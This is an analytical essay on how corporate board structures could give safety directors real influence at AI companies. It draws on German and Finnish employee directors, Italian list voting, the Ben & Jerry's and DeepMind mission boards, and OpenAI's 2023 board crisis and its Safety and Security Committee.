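The obvious explanation is that shareholders' directors can always outvote the employees' directors. Jäger and colleagues add that even in theories where a minority has real influence, it has that influence only over matters the majority doesn't care much about, and owners care about wages. In 1951 Germany gave employees half the seats at larger coal and steel companies, and the economist Jan Svejnar later found that wages in those industries had risen by 6% relative to others, which is consistent with this explanation. He had only industry averages, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

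But wages may be a poor measure of a board minority's influence, because German supervisory boards do not set them directly and unions negotiate minimum pay for whole industries. Model releases may likewise be a poor measure of a safety director's influence if the board never votes on them.

Employee directors may also influence decisions in ways that votes don't show. Supervisory board decisions are often unanimous, which could mean that the majority makes concessions beforehand or that the minority gives up. In a survey of German companies, many said they valued the knowledge that employee directors contributed.

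Evidence from Finland offers some support for the value of sharing information with employees. In 1991, Finland gave employees at companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation and let each company negotiate the form with them. Companies usually shared more information with employees but gave them little formal power. According to Jäger and Schoefer, wages rose slightly and productivity rose more. They also report that, after a 2015 reform, results at French companies were similar to those in Germany, even though labour relations are more hostile in France.

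Companies in Germany and Finland made little effort to avoid the rules, which suggests that owners did not find employee directors very costly. AI companies might therefore be persuaded to accept a safety seat, but the seat might achieve little, since owners have little reason to resist directors who rarely cost them anything. A safety director who wants to delay a profitable launch is asking owners to give up money, and German employee directors had no measurable success when their interests conflicted with the owners' over pay.

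The German study also provides little evidence about very large companies or about boards where employees hold half the seats, because fewer than 7% of the younger stock corporations reached 500 employees.

### Italy's list voting

Most listed companies in Italy have a controlling shareholder, or a few allied ones, who could fill every seat in an ordinary election. After corporate scandals that included the collapse of the dairy company Parmalat, a 2005 law required listed companies to elect their boards by list voting. Strampelli (2020) describes list voting as a distinctive feature of Italian corporate governance that has encouraged institutional investors to take an active role.

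*Dissenting Directors* (Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo, 2016) describes the Italian system at the time. Any shareholder or group with enough stock, generally 1% to 2%, could submit a ranked list of candidates. The list with the most votes supplied most of the board, but at least one director had to come from the runner-up. If a controlling shareholder's list won 53% of the votes and a list from investment funds won 20%, the funds got at least one seat on a board of nine. The law disregarded a runner-up linked to the winner, which stopped controlling shareholders from taking the reserved seat by backing a second list.

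A company's bylaws could reserve more than one seat. In 2015 institutional investors had an average of 2.3 directors at large companies and 1.3 at small ones, or between 15% and 19% of the seats. But the law could not make anyone compete for the reserved seats, and in 2014 only 39% of listed companies had a minority director.

Some funds chose to hold only a minority of board seats even when they had the votes to win more. At a few companies in 2015 and 2016, the funds' list got more votes than the supposedly dominant shareholder's, but the funds had usually nominated only a couple of people, partly because they did not want to count as controlling the company.

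### What dissenting directors did

Marchetti and colleagues searched company filings and press reports from January 2003 to February 2016 for independent directors who had openly dissented from the rest of the board. They found 54 cases at 26 companies, about a tenth of those listed in Italy. Cases rose from fewer than two a year before 2010 to about seven a year from 2010 to 2015. List voting may explain some of the increase, because it took several years to change who sat on boards, but the financial crisis probably contributed too. Italian companies do not have to publish how each director voted, so the true number of dissents is probably higher.

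| Subject of the dispute | Votes against | Abstentions | Resignations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | 3 | 0 | 16 | 19 |
| Disclosure of information | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Deals with insiders or related companies | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Investments, mergers and restructuring | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Other | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| All subjects | 23 | 5 | 26 | 54 |

Only three of the disputes concerned investments, mergers or restructuring, the business decisions most like a model release. Directors objected far more often to the company's governance, its disclosures, or deals that might favour insiders. A controlling shareholder is most likely to profit at other shareholders' expense in these areas, so it makes sense that directors elected by those other shareholders would concentrate on them. The Italian record therefore provides little evidence about whether a minority would resist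 a risky product that was expected to make every shareholder richer.

Directors elected from minority lists accounted for 42.5% of the open disputes, far above their share of board seats. They accounted for only 5.4% of the 73 cases in which independent directors left or abstained without a quarrel. Disputes were more common at companies with less concentrated ownership and at those where the chief executive did not also chair the board. Age, sex and education made no clear difference. This suggests that how a director reaches the board matters more than these personal traits, and it is some of the best evidence for letting an outside body fill a safety seat.

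The directors who dissented were also better paid, averaging about €113,000 a year compared with €45,000 for those who left or abstained quietly. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that well-paid directors have better alternatives and so feel freer to speak. But a higher fee also gives a director more to lose, so the pay gap is weak evidence for paying safety directors generously.

Over two days, a company's shares rose 2.7% more than expected when a director resigned in protest, but fell 0.7% when a director voted against the board, or 1% if that director came from a minority list. Each of the first two figures is based on only 19 events, and share prices don't show whether the board changed its mind.

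Italian law gives directors a reason to record their objections. Directors are not liable for harm from a board decision they opposed if they were not negligent, promptly had their dissent entered in the minutes, and notified the statutory auditors, who check that the company obeys the law. A director who resigns without recording a dissent does not get this protection.

The effect of dissent on a director's career is less certain. Marchetti and colleagues cite research by Cassandra Marshall, which found that American directors who resigned in open disagreement lost a net 85% of their board seats over the next five years. Of two studies of Chinese companies, one found that dissenters often stopped serving as directors altogether, and the other found that they gained appointments. If the American result is typical, a safety director who hopes for a long career on corporate boards has a strong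 reason to stay quiet.

### Measuring capture

The first of those Chinese studies, by Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna, also shows how the choice of directors can lead to capture. The chair of a Chinese company almost always picks its independent directors, often from their social circle. Ma and Khanna found that directors with social ties to the chair were less likely to dissent, and that directors became more likely to do so after the chair who appointed them left.

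In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen measured something similar, the share of directors who joined after the current chief executive took office. They call this share "co-option", on the theory that chief executives influence who joins the board and that newcomers feel some loyalty in return. As co-option rose, a chief executive's job depended less on the company's performance. Pay rose without becoming correspondingly more dependent on results, and companies invested more.

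They then counted only the independent directors who had joined the board before the chief executive took office. If eight of a board's ten directors meet the usual definition of independence, but six of those eight joined under the current chief executive, the independent share falls from 80% to 20%. This stricter measure was a better predictor of how well a board monitored its chief executive than the usual one.

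Social ties have a similar effect. Hwang and Kim found in *It pays to have friends* that 87% of the boards in their data were independent in the usual sense of having few financial or family ties to the company or its chief executive. Only 62% were independent when social ties were also counted. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives significantly less and tied pay and job security more closely to performance.

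Charitable giving can also compromise a director whom stock-exchange rules treat as independent. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* reports that chief executives received more excess pay when the company donated to charities connected with members of the board's pay committee. The same problem could arise at AI companies, because many people qualified to be safety directors work at universities or non-profit institutes that need funding. A company could donate to a director's employer without paying the director anything.

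### Is conventional independence enough?

Some researchers interpret co-option more favourably. A board that dismisses its chief executive after one bad year discourages projects that take five years to produce returns, so a looser link between performance and job security can be sensible. *The bright side of co-opted boards* links co-option to more innovation, and attributes the effect mainly to independent directors who joined under the current chief executive. *The effect of co-opted directors on firm risk during a stressful time* found that companies with more co-opted directors had significantly lower risk during the 2008 financial crisis. However, *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (Miah and Hasan, 2025) connects co-option with takeover defences, higher executive pay and poor financial performance. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field,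 describes both favourable and unfavourable findings.

These are mostly correlations, and successful chief executives stay longer, so they accumulate more co-opted directors. Defenders of conventional independence can also argue that a director who knows the chief executive socially may hear about problems earlier than a stranger would.

Even if co-option helps innovation, that offers little reassurance about safety, because these studies, like those of proxy access, measure effects on the company rather than on the public. Co-option is also an imperfect measure of whom a director depends on, because it counts a newcomer chosen by an outside body the same as a friend of the chief executive. To show that its safety directors are independent, an AI company would do better to disclose who proposed them, who can remove them, and which of their employers it funds.

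In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani argue for changing who votes on independent directors. Company law relies on these directors to protect public investors when their interests conflict with a controlling shareholder's. But the controlling shareholder elects those directors and can keep or remove them. Rules against financial and family ties eliminate some reasons to favour the controlling shareholder, but give directors no reason to protect anyone else's interests.

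They propose making some independent directors accountable to public investors, who would elect them or at least be able to veto their election. These directors would have a central role when the controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest, such as in a buyout of the other investors, but could not veto ordinary business decisions. Italy's list voting already achieves part of this.

Bebchuk and Hamdani's main objection to conventional independence is that it gives a director no clear reason to oppose the person who controls their reappointment, and the Italian evidence on who dissents supports them. Those who think conventional independence is enough do not answer this objection, but they argue that controlling shareholders usually have a great deal of their own money in the company, that directors have reputations to protect, and that courts can review deals that benefit insiders.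 They also warn that a director who answers to one group of investors might serve that group's private aims or divide the board. Italian share prices fell after minority directors voted against the board, which could mean that investors dislike such divisions, but could equally mean that the dissent revealed bad news.

### Who would elect a safety director

The proposal would be less effective at promoting AI safety than at preventing self-dealing. When a founder sells an asset to the company at an inflated price, the other shareholders lose money, so they have a reason to elect directors who will block such deals. But those shareholders may support a founder who wants to release a dangerous but profitable model. Directors who answered to them would have little reason to object unless an accident seemed likely to cost the company more than the release would earn.

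Employees might be a better electorate for a safety director. German employee directors often sit on works councils, which represent staff in the workplace, so they can learn about problems without relying on executives. Unions train them for the role. An AI company could similarly let its technical staff elect a director, who would hear from the people who run the safety tests. But those staff depend on the company for their jobs and often own its shares, so many of them would also lose money if a release were delayed.

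The people a dangerous system might harm have no comparable way to choose a director. German employees can vote out a representative who neglects them, and Italian funds can drop a disappointing director from their next list. The public doesn't own the shares or work at the company, and most people would not learn that a safety director had failed them until after an accident. An appointing body can act on the public's behalf, as Anthropic's trust is meant to do, but that trust's members choose their own successors and the public cannot vote them out. Publishing how safety directors vote would help outsiders notice a captured one, but someone with the power to replace that director would still have to act.

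## Independent mission boards under a parent company: Ben & Jerry's and DeepMind

Other directors can outvote the minority directors on German and Italian boards. The obvious remedy is to give outsiders a majority, as the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's did when the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it in 2000. Its independent directors chose their own successors, and a contract barred Unilever from removing them, but all of them had left the board by late January 2026.

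### The 2000 merger agreement

Unilever paid $43.60 a share, or $326 million, for Ben & Jerry's, which had annual sales of $237 million (Unilever, 2000). The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, had made the company known for political activism and wanted that to continue. The terms of the merger agreement are public because Cohen later filed it in court with the *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (Cohen, 2022).

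The agreement set up a board of eleven: seven independent directors, two directors chosen by an outside company called Meadowbrook Lane, one chosen by Unilever's American subsidiary, and the chief executive. Terms lasted a year, but the independent directors nominated the candidates for their own seats and Unilever had to elect them. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

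The agreement divided control of the company as follows.

| Matter | Who decided | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" | It had to work with the chief executive |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | A board majority could block the chief executive | It had to reasonably find a conflict with the essential integrity of the brand |
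| Hiring, paying and removing the chief executive | Unilever | It had to consult a committee of two directors in good faith |
| Annual business plan | Unilever, if the parties could not agree | It had to try to reach agreement first |
| Finances, operations and everything else | Unilever | It could not stop the company from keeping the agreement's promises |

The board could therefore stop the chief executive from launching a product, but the chief executive depended on Unilever for his job.

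### Sales in the West Bank

Disputes stayed mostly private for two decades. The *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Ben & Jerry's Foundation, 2026), a brief for the independent directors, the company and its charitable foundation, credits the board with preventing the closure of a Vermont factory and resisting cheaper ingredients.

In 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided to end sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. The directors' lawyers claim Unilever supported the decision at first, but Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that the board acted over Unilever's objections. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes their account of the consequences: counter-boycotts, lawsuits, almost $1 billion of divestment by state pension funds, and a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion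 in Unilever's market value over the following months. The dispute probably doesn't explain all of that fall, since Unilever also warned of rising costs that summer, and its unpopular bid for GSK's consumer-health business became public in January 2022.

Unilever bypassed the board in June 2022 by selling Ben & Jerry's Israeli rights to Avi Zinger, the local licensee, who wanted to keep selling in the settlements. The brand's agreement with Unilever let the board block licensing decisions by the chief executive, but Unilever made this deal itself. Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted five to two to sue, with both Unilever appointees opposed, and that Unilever replied that the sale had already closed.

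In August 2022 a federal judge refused to halt the sale because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The merger agreement stated that any breach would cause irreparable damage, but this did not persuade him.

The parties settled that December. Zinger kept the rights, so the board lost on the issue it had sued over. According to the directors' brief, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to seek its approval for decisions affecting the brand or mission. It also agreed to give $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and later to pay a total of $20 million to Canaan Fair Trade, which supports Palestinian farmers.

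### Political statements and the chief executive

The directors sued again in November 2024. They alleged that Unilever had blocked a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, then three more statements within six months, and had threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members individually. They later added that an executive had barred a January 2025 Inauguration Day post about the minimum wage, healthcare, abortion and climate change because it mentioned Donald Trump.

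Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The owners could also argue that Ben & Jerry's should not mention a president by name, because its charter describes the social mission as "progressive, nonpartisan". The directors could answer that the company had criticised presidents' policies for decades.

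The next dispute concerned David Stever, the chief executive. The directors allege that a senior Unilever executive told him in February 2024, "You need to fix your board", and threatened to fire him if its members didn't change. In March 2025 Unilever told the board that it would replace Stever within days. The directors complain that Unilever gave them four days to respond and withheld the documents they needed. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily.

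Even if the directors are right, the agreement gave them only a right to be consulted. A safety board would have the same problem if its decisions depended on an executive whom the parent could dismiss for cooperating with it.

In September 2025 Greenfield resigned from Ben & Jerry's. Fortune (2025) quotes his letter, in which he blamed the loss of the independence he and Cohen had negotiated.

### The spin-off and the term limits

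Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would separate its ice-cream business (van den Hoek, 2025, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*). Ben & Jerry's new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, became independent in December 2025, and Unilever kept a 19.9% stake. Magnum had assured investors that the spin-off would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed.

Within days, according to the directors' brief, Magnum adopted new rules that limited directors to nine years, counting years already served, and required them to sign a new code of conduct. It removed Mittal immediately and told two others to resign by the end of the year. It also refused to seat Chris Miller, a former employee nominated by the independent directors, after its chief executive called his appointment "excellent news". The directors also accuse Magnum of changing the quorum rules so that the board could meet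 without them.

Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported in January that six of the eight directors had left, three of them because of the term limits. The remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

The directors argue that Magnum cannot get around a ban on removing them by declaring them ineligible. Magnum says it only brought Ben & Jerry's into line with the merger agreement and ordinary corporate practice, as Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. The owners also argue that the directors gave up their right to object by accepting bylaw changes in 2022. The directors reply that those changes did not include term limits.

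The text of the agreement seems to favour the directors on term limits. It sets no maximum tenure, and it defines an "Ineligible Director" narrowly, as someone who was on the board in 2000 and obstructed or disparaged the merger. The dispute over the code of conduct is less clear, because the agreement required directors to follow Unilever's code. But the directors claim the new code would have given Magnum control over their personal phones and social media.

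In *Guilbeau*, a Delaware case about an eliminated board seat, the shareholders had signed an agreement that allowed others to abolish the seat. The Ben & Jerry's directors had a much stronger contract, but Magnum still forced them off the board by changing the bylaws. Even if a court eventually rules this unlawful, the directors will have been off the board in the meantime.

In April 2026 they asked for an emergency order before a board meeting. Judge Kevin Castel refused because they had waited nearly four months, but he ordered Magnum to start handing over documents and making executives available for questioning, according to benjerry1, a newsletter sympathetic to the founders.

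### Who was allowed to sue

On August 21, 2026, Castel dismissed most of the lawsuit, including the censorship claims. He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on the company's behalf. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) notes that disputes over payments and board governance could continue.

The merger agreement helps to explain this outcome. It generally lets only the parties enforce its promises, and those parties were Ben & Jerry's and two Unilever subsidiaries. Directors may also enforce the rules on appointments and removals, as may a nominee whom the owner refuses to seat, but there is no such exception for the clauses on the social mission or the brand. If directors can't sue on the company's behalf, only the company can enforce those clauses, and its management answers to the parent.

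The directors had argued that this reading made their authority illusory because it relied on Unilever to police itself. The objection is serious, but Castel held that the agreement's "plain meaning" was against them.

Elsewhere in the same document, the drafters solved this problem for certain promises to employees, such as keeping the company's living-wage policy. They gave Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman the right to enforce those promises and made Unilever's subsidiary pay their reasonable legal fees, but they named no such enforcer for the social mission.

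Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors five days after the ruling. *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that they have experience in environmental and social justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech. *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that the company selected them, although the agreement left that choice to the independent directors. Cohen called the appointments improper, and a spokesperson responded that they gave the company the governance that the merger agreement required.

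On September 4 Magnum filed counterclaims against Mittal, seeking to show that she breached her fiduciary duties. News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture* describes allegations that she abused colleagues, appointed friends to the board and channelled about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called the claims an attempt at intimidation, and she is suing for defamation. No court has ruled on the allegations, but a board that chooses its own members is open to the kind of favouritism Magnum describes. The counterclaims also show that an outside director who sues an owner may be sued in return.

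The Ben & Jerry's Foundation received more than $68 million from Unilever over 24 years, but Magnum stopped its funding. Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* reports that the foundation will suspend operations on December 31, 2026 unless it wins in court, and that it expects the case to continue into 2027.

In late October the founders were exploring a plan to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum and give employees shares in it. Magnum replied that the brand was not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand*. Cohen has turned to boycotts and publicity, telling Fortune (2026) that a company with "all the money in the world for lawyers" is hard to beat in court.

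Ben & Jerry's continued its activism after losing its independent directors. Food Processing's *Ben & Jerry's Shows its New Social Activism* (2026) describes a campaign called "Fudge Fascism" and a post criticising the Trump administration over mail-in voting. This weakens the claim that the owner has silenced the brand altogether, but the owner can now decide which causes are acceptable.

### DeepMind's negotiations with Google

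The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, wanted outside oversight of their technology. When Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million, the founders secured a commitment to create an ethics board and a promise that nobody would use the technology for weapons or surveillance.

*The Economist*'s magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that the two companies had also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It would have given the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) that DeepMind developed. The companies have not published the agreement. The ethics board reportedly met only once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

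The founders then tried to get a separate legal structure for DeepMind. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the three, writes in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that the plan was for DeepMind to become a "global interest company", with independent trustees in addition to the directors who ran the business.

Parmy Olson's May 2021 article in the Wall Street Journal is the fullest contemporary report of the negotiations. DeepMind's founders had told staff about the planned separation in 2017. They later considered a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form without shareholders that is common among charities. Google's parent, Alphabet, would have kept funding DeepMind and received an exclusive licence to its technology, but could not have used it for weapons or surveillance.

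Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting the separation. That April, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the lab's work instead. Suleyman recalls years of discussions with lawyers that never produced a structure everyone could accept.

DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost £477 million in 2019 and depended on Alphabet for money and computing power. The founders could threaten to resign, but Google would have kept the company. They were also asking for more independence after they had already sold DeepMind, whereas Cohen and Greenfield had negotiated theirs as a condition of selling Ben & Jerry's.

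The promise about weapons did not last either. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. In February 2025 Google removed from its published principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the change.

### What an enforceable right is worth

If the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement was a binding contract, it probably had the same flaw as the mission clauses at Ben & Jerry's. After the sale, Google owned DeepMind, the only other party to the agreement. DeepMind could hardly sue Google without Google's permission, and no outsider is known to have had a right to enforce the agreement.

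The Ben & Jerry's directors had an enforceable right to their seats. That right led to a settlement promising $25 million in payments, gave them access to the owner's documents, and put much of the dispute on the public record. But the directors spent years in litigation and, so far, have not been restored to the board. DeepMind's founders avoided such litigation, but they had no comparable way to make Google explain its actions in court.

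Drawing on both cases, an AI company's founders could negotiate safety protections before selling to a larger firm, since these would be much harder to obtain afterward. The sale agreement could give an outside body the right to enforce every safety clause, require the parent to pay that body's legal fees, and forbid changes to eligibility or quorum rules without the body's consent. It could also cover the parent's own actions, since Unilever's sale of the Israeli rights shows how an owner can get around a veto over the subsidiary's management.

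### The owner's case for control

Fried and Reiter think arrangements like this one are a mistake. They use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that people appointed to guard a mission will hurt both investors and the mission, and they extend the argument to the OpenAI Foundation. On their account, the Ben & Jerry's directors imposed huge losses on Unilever and got the opposite of what they wanted, because Zinger gained permanent rights to sell in the settlements.

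The argument about responsibility is strong. A parent is not usually liable for its subsidiary's debts, but investors, customers and governments still hold it responsible for what the subsidiary does. Investors sued Unilever over its disclosures about the board's decision, and pension funds sold Unilever's shares. The independent directors did not bear those losses, and Unilever could not replace them. Google could likewise have argued that it should not spend billions on a laboratory whose trustees might refuse to let it use the results.

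But Unilever chose to accept these limits. The directors' lawyers claim the promises were a condition of Unilever's winning bid, and they quote its former counsel as saying that Unilever could not "run out the clock". An owner that buys a company on such terms has a weaker complaint when the board uses its powers.

Trustees who delay an AI model could cost a parent company far more than an ice cream boycott would, which strengthens the case for letting the parent overrule them. But an unsafe model could hurt people who have no stake in the company, and a parent that can overrule every costly objection could put its own finances ahead of their safety.

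## OpenAI: the 2023 dismissal and the Safety and Security Committee

Ben & Jerry's independent directors lost to the company's owner, but the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had no owner above it in November 2023. Its directors answered to no shareholders, chose their own successors and ran the nonprofit that controlled the whole enterprise. They dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed within five days to take him back.

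### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board stayed in control. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary without getting a board seat.

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left that year and the board did not fill their seats, so four votes became a majority. On November 17, four of the six remaining directors voted to dismiss Altman and remove him from the board. They were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who lost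 his position as chair and resigned from OpenAI the same day.

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. It told Microsoft only minutes before it told the public.

Many OpenAI employees owned equity, and the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. On November 20, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI group at Microsoft. As Gioino recounts, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened in a letter to follow them. Sutskever also signed the letter, and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Investors had no vote, but some explored suing the board, and the company could not pay for its research without their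 money.

The directors could legally have stood by the dismissal. Only the four who had voted for it remained on the board, and three of them had not publicly changed their minds. But if the staff had left, the directors would have had little left to govern, and the staff might have continued the same research at Microsoft, under a board with no duty to OpenAI's mission.

The two sides reached a deal late on November 21. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two outsiders joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The departing directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back immediately, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

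### The directors' explanations

In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner accused Altman of withholding information from the board, misrepresenting events and in some cases lying. She said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever later testified that he had written the other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Gioino reports that at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former directors also testified that Altman had misled them. The jury ruled against Musk.

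The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman rejoined the board that month.

The episode therefore tested whether a board could replace a chief executive, and did not directly test whether it could stop a dangerous release. But the two questions are connected if Toner is right about the safety processes, because directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them cannot judge whether a model is safe. Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.

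Other safety decisions might meet less resistance than the dismissal did. The directors had dismissed a popular leader without explaining why, and had apparently not prepared for the reaction of the staff or of Microsoft. A board that delayed one model by a month and published its reasons would threaten employees' wealth much less. This is an argument for giving safety directors a veto over releases, which they could use without first replacing the chief executive.

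### Microsoft's observer seat

Microsoft wanted to avoid another surprise. On November 29, 2023, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a board observer. Microsoft executive Dee Templeton took the role.

Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying the new board had made enough progress that the role was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in the European Union, Britain and the United States were examining its relationship with OpenAI at the time, and Microsoft may not have wanted the seat to be taken as evidence of influence over the company.

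Microsoft had its greatest known influence over OpenAI's board before it had an observer there. That influence came from supplying OpenAI's computing power and being able to offer jobs to the whole staff. A safety organisation with an observer seat would have similar access to the boardroom, but no comparable leverage if the directors ignored it.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had dismantled a team focused on AI safety weeks earlier, and that Altman would lead the new committee. At first, the SSC could only make recommendations.

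Altman left the committee that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). It then had four members: the chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. The board gave them authority to delay a model's release.

OpenAI soon proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, objected, and OpenAI changed the plan. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to KPBS (2025), the Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, and the stake was worth $130 billion.

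The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out the terms. The Foundation controls the PBC through special shares called Class N stock, and would keep control even if its 26% stake shrank. It alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell the company or, with some exceptions, to issue other shares that vote on directors. These approval rights protect against the kind of amendment that abolished the preferred shareholders' seat in *Guilbeau*.

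The SSC is a committee of the Foundation, not of the company it oversees. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. California also required a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. A board can normally take back powers it has given a committee, but the Foundation would break its agreement with California if it took these powers from the SSC. It must also give the attorney general advance notice of any material change.

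The agreements also require the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

This rule is much stricter than the balancing that the law requires of an ordinary PBC's directors, but it restricts only the reasons they can act on, so they could still reach the same decision for a permitted reason. A director could vote to release a model because they sincerely believe that a delay would help a less careful competitor and so harm humanity, but not because a delay would cost $5 billion. Proving which reason was decisive would be difficult. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, says that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security issues. For example, a decision about how many staff to assign to testing could be a safety issue or an ordinary budget matter.

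### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation can dismiss PBC directors who neglect safety, but in early September 2026 nine of its ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board. To replace that board, a majority of the Foundation's directors would have had to vote against themselves or their fellow directors.

The attorneys general allowed this overlap but limited it. Kolter may not join the PBC's board while he chairs the SSC. He can attend all of the board's meetings as an observer and receives everything its members regularly receive. By late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, at least one more director had to serve only on the Foundation's board.

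The rule requires at least two Foundation directors who do not serve on the PBC's board, but it does not cap the number who may serve on both. The Foundation would still comply if it expanded its board to twenty directors and put eighteen of them on the PBC's board.

Six of the ten directors also have business ties to OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company is a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which also buy from OpenAI. The PBC must have a majority of independent directors, but its own board decides which relationships compromise a director's judgment.

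Such ties don't guarantee loyalty to management. D'Angelo was already running Quora when he voted to dismiss Altman. But a director whose company is a customer and wants early access to a new model has a reason to favour its release, and may still qualify as independent under stock-exchange definitions.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

On September 9, 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots on human judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models.

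Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. But the OpenAI Foundation announced that he is a full member of its own board and only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

Because Christiano sits only on the Foundation's board, he appears to fill the second seat that the attorneys general required, about seven weeks before the October deadline. The Foundation linked his appointment to its commitments to them but did not say outright that he satisfied this one. California's text refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025 but more naturally means someone on the board at the deadline. Delaware's version requires only two directors who are not on the PBC's board.

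His appointment increased the Foundation's board to eleven members, nine of whom also serve on the PBC's board. Kolter and Christiano would need four allies to win a vote on the Foundation's board. On the SSC, they would need only one for a three-to-two majority if its other members are still the three from 2024, all of whom sit on both boards.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but cautioned that these figures were his personal beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

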